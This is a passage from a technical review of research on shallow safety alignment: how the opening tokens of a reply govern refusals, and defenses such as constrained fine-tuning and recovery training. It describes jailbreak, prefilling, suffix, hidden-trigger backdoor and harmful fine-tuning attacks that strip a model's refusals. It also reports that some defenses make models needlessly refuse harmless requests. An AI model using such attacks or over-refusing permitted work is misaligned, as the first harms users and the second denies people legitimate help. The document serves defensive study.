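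Yang and colleagues then fixed the first token of the reply as "Safety". On StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of harmful replies fell from 49.2% to 20.1% for the smaller model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the larger one. Longer phrases of up to eight tokens were not consistently better, with harmful shares of 15.7% to 27.8% for the smaller model and 3.5% to 10.5% for the larger.

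So one first token does have a large gap in future safety, but the models almost never produce it. The gap is 0.29 for one model and 0.33 for the other, so moving 0.04 of probability to this token would make replies safer by a little over 0.01. Training, however, changes logits, and the logit version of the lemma also multiplies by the token's own probability. If the model gives "Safety" a probability of one in a million, the effect per unit of logit is about 0.0000003, and reinforcement learning would need about a million sampled replies before one was likely to begin with it. Because the token is so rare, the harm information at the first token would also be close to zero, even though the right first token can prevent most harmful replies.

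This shows that both measures can miss an option that a model hardly ever takes, because they describe the choices it makes now.

The improvement came with more errors on XSTest, which mainly tests for needless refusals. With the eight-token phrase, the error rate rose from 13.2% to 38.0% for the smaller model and from 5.2% to 22.4% for the larger. A fixed opening also applies to harmless requests, and refusing them does not lower the safety score. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) raises the same concern about current defenses for reasoning models, which may mostly make models refuse more instead of helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It also finds that these models often encode the decision to refuse or comply early in their reasoning.

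To find the cause, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each model's internal state pointed in a direction associated with refusal, and compared each reasoning model with an ordinary chat model from the same family. The values were fairly similar while the models read a harmful request. At the first generated token, the value dropped sharply in the reasoning model but not in the chat model. Adding the refusal direction back at that token alone cut the rate of harmful replies to 15.0% and 7.4%, about as much as the best fixed words did. The drop cannot be specific to harmful requests, though, because the larger model also showed a noticeable drop on harmless ones.

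In a further test, Yang and colleagues trained an artificial token, a set of numbers that does not correspond to any word, to make the models safer. Placing it directly before the reply reduced harmful replies to 4.8% and 2.2%. When they placed a second token, trained in the same way, at the front of the user's prompt, the harmful share was 64.9% and 41.9%, higher than with no added token. The benefit seems to depend on placing the token where the prompt ends and the reply begins.

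### A change in safety that starts at the first token

Fixed openings show what a first token can do, but not how often a real change in a model's safety acts through that token. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) examines a change meant to make models faster to serve, not to affect their safety. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and operators can speed it up by using fewer of them. The study tested how this affects refusals in nine models, using 472 harmful requests inside a template that tells the model not to refuse.

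The share of harmful replies from Qwen1.5-MoE rose from 46.6% to 65.0% when the model used three experts per token instead of four, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than a point. Two other models also became significantly less safe when they used about two thirds of their usual experts. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 replies turned from safe to harmful, and 92 of these differed from the original model's reply at the first token. When the safety label stayed the same, the two replies typically first differed at around the tenth token. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 41 of 63 newly harmful replies differed at the first token.

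The replies diverged at the first token, but this does not prove that the token made them harmful, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues combined the two versions of each model. In one test, the version with fewer experts generated the first token and the original model generated the rest. In the other, the original generated the first token and the version with fewer experts generated the rest. The table gives the rise in the share of harmful replies, in percentage points.

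| Model | Fewer experts throughout | Fewer experts for the first token only | Fewer experts after the first token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 18.4 | 16.7 | 2.5 |
| OLMoE | 9.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

The middle column is the first token's contribution in the exact formula, with future safety taken from the original model. That contribution is 91% of the total on Qwen1.5-MoE, 62% on OLMoE and about half on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the effect was not statistically significant. On Qwen1.5-MoE, all other positions together had a much smaller effect, although they make up almost the entire reply.

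These results show little sign of the overlap in the two-choice example, where improving one fork greatly reduced the value of improving the other, so the separate gains added up to far more than the combined gain. The last two columns add up to 19.3 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and 9.7 for OLMoE, close to the totals. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite they fall 2.3 points short of the total, but rerunning an unmodified model with the prompts in a different order changed the harmful share by up to 2.75 points.

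The models always chose the most probable token in these tests, which could have exaggerated the role of the opening. If "I" and "Sure" are almost equally likely as first tokens, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change which one the model picks. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen1.5-MoE with random sampling, and the harmful share rose by about the same amount, between 16.5 and 17.6 points. The shift in probability must therefore have been substantial on many requests.

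The replies changed at the first token, partly because of how the model read the request. OLMoE became no less safe when it used all its experts to read all but the last token of the prompt and fewer for everything afterward, including choosing the first token of the reply. When it used fewer experts for that part of the prompt and all of them for the last prompt token and the first eight tokens of the reply, the share of harmful replies rose by 8.9 points. The lemma takes next-token probabilities as given, so it can locate the effect at the opening but can't identify what in the model produced it.

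Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues propose using all experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply. On 889 new requests, this removed 90% of the rise in harmful replies across the three models. Using all experts for only the prompt and the first token removed 81%, so including the next seven tokens made a modest difference.

The first token mattered much less when the prompt dictated how the reply should begin. With such a template, the newly harmful replies of Qwen1.5-MoE diverged from the original replies at around token 29. For Ling-lite, the share of harmful replies was 12.5 points above the original with the first eight tokens protected, but only 1.5 points above it with the first 32 protected. When the prompt has largely settled the opening words, a change in the model can make little difference there, and later tokens determine whether the reply is harmful. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B,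 the first token did not account for the increase in harmful replies even though the template left the opening free.

### When the first token hardly matters

In mathematics, by contrast, the first token has the same prefix weight but little effect on success. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the model's final answer is correct. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct school-level word problems, fixed each of the twenty most probable first tokens in turn, and let the model finish the solution.

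The most probable first token had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth most probable had 0.000013, about 50,000 times less. The model solved 87.7% of the problems after the most probable token and 85.4% after the twentieth. Here the chance of a correct answer takes the place of future safety in the lemma, and it differs by only 0.023 between these two tokens. Moving 0.04 of probability from one to the other would change the success rate by 0.0009. The equivalent shift toward the longest refusal in untrained Llama had about 29 times the effect on safety, although both shifts act at the first position, where the prefix probability is one. If the chance of success were the same after every first token, changing the probabilities of those tokens would not affect the success rate.

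The first token still influences the rest of the text. When Kim and No removed it from each solution and compared what remained, solutions that had begun with different tokens still differed in meaning. "First" and "Let" lead to different ways of setting out a problem, but the model can reach the right answer either way. With a harmful request, opening with an apology rather than an offer of help usually leads to a different outcome.

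They also trained a smaller Qwen model with reinforcement learning updates that left out the first token's own term. It reached an accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The lemma implies this result for a fork where all the likely tokens are about equally good.

Ordinary training nevertheless made the most probable first token even more probable. Kim and No attribute this to its frequency, because a common token appears in more successful solutions and receives credit each time. But it also appears in more failed ones. If success were equally likely after every first token, the credit and blame would cancel on average, however common the token is. The increase more likely comes from the top token's small real advantage, from chance in small samples, or from updates to later tokens that affect the first one through shared weights. Whatever the cause, a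 large change in the first-token distribution during training again does not prove that the first token decides the outcome.

Kim and No raised accuracy to 86.3% by making the model start its training solutions with a wider range of first tokens, chosen evenly from its top twenty. Accuracy was still 85.8% when the updates left out the first token's own term, so most of the benefit came from what the model learned to do after openings it would rarely have written.

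The first token sometimes matters in mathematics. For the base version of Gemma 4 31B, a newer Google model, accuracy declined as the first token became less probable. After Google trained the model further to follow instructions, accuracy varied much less with the first token's probability rank, even though the model had become more certain of its choice and put nearly all its probability on a single first token.

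## Training that acts on the opening tokens

The lemma implies that a small change in a token's probability affects safety most where the prefix probability and the gap in future safety are both large. For a blunt harmful request, that is usually at the first few tokens. The same holds for changes that reduce safety. Suppose later fine-tuning cut the two-choice model's probability of opening with a refusal from 0.95 to 0.05 and changed nothing else. The safety score would fall from 0.9455 to 0.1445. If the fine-tuning instead stopped the model from ever turning back after a complying opening, the score would fall only to 0.9405. A developer therefore has reason to train the opening tokens for safety and to protect them during further training.

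### How fast fine-tuning undoes the opening

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which changed the first few tokens of its replies most. Six updates raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. Most of the rise came between the second and fourth updates, and the share was 76.4% after the fourth. Each update used 64 examples, so the six updates covered the dataset only about four times.

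Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the model less safe. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two ordinary tasks, writing database queries (SQL Create Context) and summarizing chats (SAMSum). After ten updates, the share of harmful replies was 13.6% for the query task and 22.1% for the summary task. After more than 600 updates, it was 14.9% and 25.5%, so nearly all of the loss of safety happened in the first ten updates.

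Qi and colleagues attribute this to earlier training, which had made the model assign very high probability to opening helpful replies with a stock phrase of agreement. The task answers start without that phrase, so their first tokens have low probability and produce large gradients. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large early updates also disturb the refusals that begin at the same position. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the kernel would carry the change from harmless prompts to harmful ones.

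None of this proves that changes to the opening tokens made the model less safe, since the later tokens changed as well. A better test is to keep the model's probabilities for the opening tokens nearly fixed during fine-tuning and see whether the model stays safe.

### Limiting change at the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues did this by changing the loss. For each token in a training answer, let *r* be its current probability divided by its probability under the original safety-trained model. The ordinary loss is −log *P*. The constrained loss is

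(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^(−β)),

where β sets how tight the limit is and can differ by position. The gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight of 2/(1 + *r*^β). At the start of training *r* is 1, so the weight is 1 and the two losses act identically. As a token becomes more probable than it was originally, the weight shrinks and the model learns less from it. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which gives these weights:

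| Position | Token twice as probable | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token (β = 0.5) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Tokens 2–5 (β = 2) | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| Later tokens (β = 0.1) | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

If a token starts with a probability of 0.5, its probability can at most double, so the limit mainly affects tokens that had a very low probability under the original model, such as those that start a harmful answer. The loss can slow the learning of a harmful opening almost to a stop, but it can't undo what the model has already learned, because the weight never becomes negative.

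Qi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of attack and three ordinary tasks. One attack trained the model on harmful examples, another trained it to see itself as absolutely obedient, and the third trained it to comply only when a hidden trigger phrase was present. The table gives the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary loss | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, constrained |
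|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Hidden trigger (present) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Constrained fine-tuning reduced task performance only slightly compared with ordinary fine-tuning, except in mathematics on Llama-2. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that model's GSM8K accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%, a gain about a quarter smaller. There was no loss on Gemma.

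Applying the same β to every token tests whether the position of the limit matters. With β at 2 for every token, Llama-2 was even safer, with only 0.5% of its replies harmful after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, but its GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%. With β at 0.1 for every token, the harmful examples were almost as effective as before, with 86.2% of replies harmful. A tight limit on the first five tokens therefore provided most of the safety of a tight limit on every token, while leaving the model able to learn. This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning acts largely through the opening tokens.

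The evidence for the constrained loss from harmless tasks is weaker than the table suggests. Since the constrained loss has no effect at the first update, Qi and colleagues combined it with a warm-up, in which the step size grows gradually over the first ten updates. The ordinary runs in the table had no warm-up. When they added one to ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful share fell from 23.4% to 3.8% after SAMSum and from 15.4% to 3.3% after SQL Create Context, with no loss of task performance. Adding the constrained loss lowered these shares by less than another percentage point, and without warm-up it left SAMSum at 23.1%. Warm-up therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction on harmless data. On the harmful examples, warm-up alone did nothing (89.4%), and the constrained loss was essential.

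### Previewing the start of the answer

Another way to limit how much training changes the opening tokens is to make them easier to predict. *LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by editing the training data, leaving the loss function unchanged. The "real" version adds the first six tokens of the answer to the end of the instruction. The model can then predict those tokens by copying them, so their loss and gradient are small. The "virtual" version puts a fixed neutral sentence about solving the problem both in the instruction and at the start of the answer, so the instruction reveals none of the true answer. After training, users write their prompts as usual, without these additions.

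The method relies on the model learning its new opening only for prompts that contain a preview. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and SAMSum. They measured how often it replied safely to harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak (an attack designed to get around refusals). The SAMSum score measures word overlap with a reference summary.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K: safe, plain / jailbreak | GSM8K accuracy | SAMSum: safe, plain / jailbreak | SAMSum score |
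|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 99.4% / 90.3% | 26.7% | 99.4% / 90.3% | 25.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.7% / 47.0% | 42.9% | 69.1% / 30.6% | 52.7 |
| Constrained loss | 98.8% / 50.3% | 35.6% | 69.7% / 36.1% | 50.1 |
| Real preview | 98.5% / 60.6% | 38.2% | 94.9% / 49.4% | 51.1 |
| Virtual preview | 99.4% / 62.4% | 40.8% | 96.7% / 56.7% | 51.7 |

With the virtual preview, the model stayed about as safe on plain requests as before, but its accuracy fell by two points on GSM8K and one point on SAMSum. Training took 2.6% longer. A longer real preview made the model safer still but tended to lower accuracy, presumably because the model was shown more of what it was supposed to learn. Using a string of random letters as the fixed sentence worked almost as well, which suggests that the protection does not come from the sentence's meaning.

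Liu and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the original model along harmful answers. Their models diverged less than the other fine-tuned models at the first four tokens, and about as much at tokens five to eight. This fits the idea that fine-tuned models stay safe because their predictions for the opening tokens change little, although the comparison includes too few models to rule out other causes.

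It is odd that the constrained loss did so poorly on SAMSum. About 30% of replies were unsafe here, whereas Qi and colleagues reported 3.2% harmful replies for the same model and task. They counted a reply as harmful only if it got the worst of five harm ratings, which may explain some of the gap. But a missing warm-up could produce a similar result, since their own run without one gave 23.1%.

### Protecting selected words

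The opening matters for refusals partly because of the words that appear there. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore protect particular words instead of positions. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions and identified the tokens whose probability exceeded the base model's by the most on average. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Raising the logits of the top 50 at every step of generation cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the top 50 increased the success rate only to 41.5%, so the model evidently had other ways to avoid a harmful answer.

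During fine-tuning, they add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss = ordinary loss + 3 × *D*(original ‖ fine-tuned).

The divergence *D* covers only the 50 safety tokens and applies at every position in the answer. The original model's probabilities, but not the fine-tuned model's, are also multiplied by weights that favor the tokens most typical of safe replies. Even an unchanged model would therefore receive some penalty and be pushed towards those tokens.

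When the training data are harmful, the original model predicts each next token after harmful text, which makes it less likely to refuse. Wang and colleagues correct for this by mixing in a second set of predictions, which the original model makes without the user's prompt. The second set's share of the mix depends on how widely each model spreads its probability over the safety tokens, but at the early positions it is always between about 27% and 73%. The share then decays along the answer, because the effect of the harmful text is strongest near the start.

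They tested the method by mixing 500 harmful examples into 4,500 ordinary ones. The table gives task accuracy and the share of harmful replies on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model and task | Ordinary: accuracy / harmful | Constrained loss | Safety-token penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 81.7% / 94.5% | 56.0% / 80.0% | 80.9% / 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 89.9% / 95.0% | 89.3% / 45.5% | 89.1% / 13.5% |
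| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% / 87.0% | 77.6% / 78.5% | 75.8% / 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 75.7% / 86.0% | 78.6% / 42.5% | 79.8% / 14.5% |

The constrained loss did much worse here than in its original tests. On Qwen2.5, it eliminated the whole gain in mathematics from fine-tuning (the model had scored 56.6% beforehand) and still left 80% of replies harmful. One possible reason is that training was longer. Qi and colleagues made at most about 50 updates on their harmful examples, while Wang and colleagues made around 7,500 much smaller ones. If the loss slows the learning of a harmful opening but doesn't reverse it, the model may still learn that opening after enough updates.

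Before fine-tuning, 9.5% of Llama-3.1's replies were harmful. After fine-tuning with the penalty, the share was lower, so the method seems to add refusals as well as preserve them. Wang and colleagues tracked task accuracy and harmful replies, neither of which would show whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

Emphasizing the early positions seems to add very little to the method's benefit, and far less than a good reference for what a safe model would write. Wang and colleagues tested the method by adding its parts one at a time. With a penalty over the whole vocabulary, 73.0% of HarmBench replies were harmful. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered this to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the predictions made without the prompt, which serve as the reference, lowered it to 10.5%. Concentrating that correction on the early positions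 raised it to 13.5%, though accuracy improved by 0.4 points.

### Adding fixed phrases

Developers usually remove stock introductions such as "Certainly!" from training answers. In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) tested whether keeping them would help. They fine-tuned three DeepSeek reasoning models on about 1,000 examples per subject. None, a quarter, half or all of the examples included one of five fixed phrases promising a careful, step-by-step answer.

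When every example included the phrase, the 8-billion-parameter model gave safe replies to 41% of StrongREJECT requests instead of 36%, while the smallest model became no safer. Each safety test had about 200 requests, so a five-point difference is roughly one standard error, and the safety gains could easily be chance. The 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.3%, but its score on multiple-choice factual questions fell from 56.5% to 47.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test fell from 45.0% to 37.5%.

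Tomar and colleagues attribute the gains to the high loss on the phrases. In mathematics and safety data, the loss averaged roughly 9 to 13 for words like "Certainly" and "logically", against 2 to 4 for all tokens. High loss means large gradients, and they infer that a few opening words can steer the training. But a loss of 12 corresponds to a probability of about six in a million. An average that high, in a run where every example contains one of five similar phrases, suggests that the model hardly learned to write them. Their formula also attaches the phrase to the prompt, although they discuss it as the opening of the reply. If the formula is right, the experiment is about how prompts are worded. Even a large change to an opening word improves safety only if different openings lead to replies that differ in safety, and a promise to be logical may not make the reply any safer.

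### Writing a decision before the answer

*ShallowDefend*, from the University of California, Davis and Microsoft Research, deliberately puts the safety decision near the start of the output. At each turn of a conversation, the model writes one line of assessment and one line with its decision to comply or refuse before it replies. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, where the model no longer automatically refuses at the first word.

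A visible decision makes the reward simple. The researchers grew each training conversation from a request they knew to be harmful or harmless, so a rule can check whether the decision in the last turn matches. The reward is 1 if it does and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise. This version needs no judge, but a second version uses one and also lets the model redirect the user to something safe. The model writes 16 replies for each conversation, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If all 16 contain the same decision, the model learns nothing from the group, which is the same sampling problem that rare prefixes have.

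The table covers the version with the simple rule. "Format only" means the original model was told to write the two lines but was not trained to do so. XSTest and XSB measure needless refusals, and MT-Bench rates conversation from 1 to 10.

| Model | Safe replies, five tests | Refusals, XSTest / XSB | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% / 30.0% | 6.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, format only | 66.3% | 8.0% / 33.8% | 5.61 |
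| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% / 54.4% | 5.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% / 15.6% | 6.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 71.8% | 14.8% / 37.9% | 7.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% / 56.8% | 7.36 |

The best competing methods, trained on the same conversations, reached 86.3% on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen3. The extra safety has a serious drawback, since both trained models refused more than half of the XSB requests. The average score on six general benchmarks changed by less than a point, and no single score changed by more than 2.5 points. But the researchers ran those tests as plain text completion, without the chat format or the two lines, so the scores are weak evidence of what a user would notice.

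In one variation, the reward could change only the tokens up to and including the decision. The model resisted attacks better than with training on the whole turn, but it also refused needlessly somewhat more often. So training the early part was enough to make the later part safer. Another variation removed the decision line and kept everything else. Safety then fell on every test, and against attacks written by people it fell below that of the original model. The line where the model commits to a decision seems to matter more than the reasoning before it.

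### After a forced harmful opening

All of these results are for replies that the model begins itself. Prefilling the opening tokens bypasses any protection that training gave them. Qi and colleagues found that, even before further fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful replies in 42.1% of cases after five prefilled tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% after forty. A constraint that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original preserves this weakness as well as the refusals.

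The constrained loss could even hide a new weakness, because it hardly limits learning after the fifth token, so harmful examples can still teach the model to continue a harmful answer. Suppose this lowered the two-choice model's chance of turning back from 0.1 to 0.01. The ordinary safety score would fall only from 0.9455 to 0.941, which few tests could detect, while the chance of a safe reply after a forced complying opening would drop tenfold. Qi and colleagues did not test their constrained models with forced openings, so their results don't show whether this happened.

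Liu and colleagues' jailbreak results support the same conclusion. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with the virtual preview, 99.4% of the model's replies to plain requests were safe, the same as for the original model. With a jailbreak, 62.4% were safe, compared with 90.3% for the original. The constrained loss kept 98.8% of replies safe on plain requests but only 50.3% with a jailbreak, which was barely better than no protection. Training that preserved the usual opening evidently still lost some of what had made the original model hard to attack.

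For this reason, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, object to methods that guard only the initial tokens. In their tests, Gemma-2-9B with its standard training continued harmfully after 61.0% of forced openings, compared with 5.7% after they trained it to mark and rewrite harmful passages wherever these occur. They also report that using these markers to limit change protects a model during later fine-tuning better than limiting change at the initial tokens alone.

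Training that acts on the opening tokens can still have some effect on the safety of later ones. In *ShallowDefend*, forcing the decision to comply made the untrained models mostly unsafe, but the trained ones stayed far safer, and one Llama version was about as safe as when it generated the decision itself. *ShallowDefend* also forced a decision to refuse, followed by the first tokens of a real harmful reply. A handful of these tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama lost little safety at first and gradually lost more as the forced text grew longer, whereas the trained Qwen3 was soon little safer than its untrained version. The trained models had been trained on the whole last turn, including the reply, so their added safety may come from direct training on the later tokens rather than from the decision.

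## Training on openings the model would rarely write

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case of shallow safety alignment. A model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero, but gives the rest of the answer a probability of one if someone forces that token. The model never writes the harmful answer on its own, so its safety score is perfect, but after the forced token it behaves exactly as it did before training. More training on the model's own replies can't change this because none of them starts with that token, so the harmful prefixes used in training have to come from another source.

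### Replacing the model's prefixes with chosen ones

Suppose a developer draws a starting prefix *u* from a chosen distribution *Q* and lets the model finish the reply. Training for safe endings then raises

*S*(*Q*) = Σ *Q*(*u*) × *V*(*u*),

where *V*(*u*) is again the chance of a safe ending from that prefix. The derivation of the lemma works from any starting prefix, so the change in this new score is

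Δ*S*(*Q*) ≈ Σ *W*(*h*) × Σ *F*(*h*, *i*) × Δ(*i* | *h*), with *W*(*h*) = Σ *Q*(*u*) × *P*(*h* | *u*).

The sum for *W*(*h*) runs over the supplied prefixes that *h* equals or extends. If every supplied prefix is empty, *W*(*h*) is the prefix probability and the result reduces to the original lemma.

In the two-choice model, the complying opening has a probability of 0.05. If half of the training replies start from that opening and half from an empty reply, the weight of the later fork becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. Moving 0.04 of probability from continuing to turning back now raises the training score by 0.021, compared with 0.0178 for the same shift at the opening. Even if the model learned to comply only once in a million replies, the later fork would still have a weight of at least 0.5.

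The ordinary safety score still weights the shift at the later fork by the probability of reaching that fork, so the shift raises the score by only 0.002. Ordinary tests therefore barely register the improvement from training this way, and a developer needs forced openings to measure it.

Training on openings the model would rarely write is a specific case of Kakade and Langford's remedy for unlikely states, which is to let the trainer choose where to start. Supervised fine-tuning makes this easy because the developer can write any prefix into the data.

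### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built their training data from 256 sets, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. For each example, they cut the harmful answer off after *k* tokens and put the refusal directly after it. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful part. The resulting text switches to the refusal mid-sentence and is incoherent.

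Half of the time *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random whole number from 1 to 100, so each of those lengths had a 0.5% chance. The safety examples had a weight of 0.2 in the loss. The other 0.8 was on harmless instructions paired with the original model's own answers, to preserve its ordinary behavior. The researchers applied this training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat model because Meta has not published its safety training in a form that others could rerun.

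The table gives the share of harmful replies before and after the training. The suffix attack adds automatically optimized text to the request. The sampling attack varies the settings that control how the model samples tokens.

| Test | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 forced tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 forced tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
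| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix attack, two test sets | 36.5% / 65.6% | 18.4% / 19.0% |
| Sampling attack, two test sets | 54.9% / 84.3% | 11.3% / 1.0% |

Training on the recovery examples made harmful replies after forced openings more than ten times rarer. It also raised the KL divergence from the base model at the later tokens of harmful answers, where it had been low. On one test set, the suffix attack still worked about half as often as before. It may have kept working because an optimized suffix changes the prompt, and therefore the token probabilities after every prefix, while the recovery examples contained only ordinary prompts.

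The gain came from the harmful beginnings rather than from the 256 extra refusals. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on the same requests and refusals without the harmful beginnings, 75.3% of replies were still harmful after 25 forced tokens. This control also bears on whether learning to refuse at the start of a reply spreads to later forks through shared weights. Here it evidently did not spread far, but the model already refused, so it had little left to learn at the start that could spread.

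### A penalty for failing to recover

Young adds a term to the usual training objective that uses a list of recovery tokens, such as "I" or "Sorry", which suggest the model is about to change course. At each position in a harmful text drawn from *Q*, the term penalizes the model in proportion to the probability that its next token is not on the list. The penalty at position *t* has weight μγ^(*t*−1), where μ sets the overall level and γ, which is at most 1, can reduce the weight at later positions.

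The effect at a single prefix takes only a few lines to derive. Let *p* be the base model's probability of writing a recovery token there and *r* the trained model's, and write β for the strength of the penalty. Within each group of tokens, recovery and other, the cheapest solution keeps the base model's proportions. Only *r* is then left to choose, and it should minimize

β(1 − *r*) + *r* log(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)).

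The first part is the penalty and the rest is the KL divergence from the base model. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β.

The penalty adds β to the log-odds of recovery, which multiplies the odds by e^β. With β = 3, the odds go up twentyfold. A recovery probability of 10% becomes 69%, one of 1% becomes 17%, and one in a million becomes one in 50,000.

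The base model must therefore already give recovery some probability. Language models technically meet this condition because they give every token a positive probability, but the probability of recovery may be minute after a long harmful passage. Young calculates that if it is one in a million, β must reach 13.8 to make recovery as likely as not. The KL divergence at that prefix would then be about 6.2, six times the divergence needed to raise the probability of recovery from 10% to 69%.

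With fading, recovery deep in a reply requires a much larger μ. When γ is 0.99, a β of 13.8 requires a μ of about 37 at position 100 and about 2,100 at position 500. When γ is 1, a μ of 13.8 is enough at every position.

The derivation gives the penalty and the KL divergence the same weight at each prefix. In the full objective, the penalty uses prefixes from *Q*, while the KL divergence uses prefixes that the model writes. Young notes in an appendix that β should then be multiplied by *Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*), and this ratio connects the recovery penalty to the lemma. In the two-choice model, if the complying opening has probability 0.5 under *Q* and 0.05 under *P*, a μ of 0.3 acts like a β of 3. If training makes the opening fifty times rarer, the same μ acts like a β of 150, and recovery becomes practically certain. As a fork becomes rarer, the standard objective gives less weight to both its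 safety gain and its KL divergence, while this objective gives less weight only to the KL divergence.

Oddly, Young's exact solution is for positions beyond the harm horizon, where by definition nothing the model writes can change how harmful the reply is. Recovery there would satisfy the penalty without making the reply any safer. The penalty is useful at prefixes where harm is still undecided. Many forced openings are such prefixes, since more than half of the original Llama-2 replies were not harmful after five forced tokens. For these prefixes, Young gives a second formula, in which the penalty adds to the effect of the ordinary harm term. In the two-choice model, a harm constant of 3 and a recovery penalty of 3 together shift the log-odds of turning back by 6, raising its probability from 10% to 98%.

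The guarantee also concerns a single token, so a model could satisfy it by writing "I" and then continuing the harmful answer in the first person. Qi and colleagues' examples are less vulnerable to this because they train the whole refusal. Still, a model with a 5% chance of genuine recovery at each token would recover within 50 tokens 92% of the time. Young offers the penalty as a theoretical basis for recovery examples but reports no training runs with it.

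### Harm in the middle of a refusal

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the start of the reply, while Lyu and colleagues' insertion test puts it later. In this test, the reply begins as a normal refusal, breaks off at a random point, and continues with a short piece of a harmful answer. The model then writes the rest. The model would almost never produce such a prefix on its own, so the prefix has even less weight in the lemma than a harmful opening does.

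Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B both continued harmfully more than 75% of the time. After further fine-tuning on plain refusals, Llama-2 did so in 76.6% of cases when 25 tokens were inserted after a refusal, and in 75.3% when the same number of tokens came at the start. The earlier refusal made almost no difference, so autoregressive consistency seems to depend on the most recent words.

They then trained the model against this. For each example, the method generates 32 candidate prefixes by inserting 50 tokens of a harmful answer at 32 random points in the refusal. It scores each candidate by the average log-probability per token of the rest of the harmful answer, minus that of the most likely of four stock refusals. It then trains the model to write the refusal after the highest-scoring candidate. The developer therefore no longer fixes the distribution *Q* in advance. Instead, *Q* follows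 the model's current weak points and shifts as training fixes them.

The table compares three ways of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same data, by the number of harmful tokens in the test. For training on harmful beginnings, Lyu and colleagues fixed the length of the beginnings at 50 tokens instead of choosing it at random.

| Test | Plain refusals | Harmful beginnings | Worst of 32 insertions |
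|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted, 25 tokens | 76.6% | 18.4% | 2.7% |
| Inserted, 50 tokens | 80.4% | 22.3% | 3.4% |
| Inserted, 100 tokens | 85.8% | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| Forced beginning, 25 tokens | 75.3% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| Forced beginning, 50 tokens | 80.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Forced beginning, 100 tokens | 84.3% | 20.9% | 21.2% |

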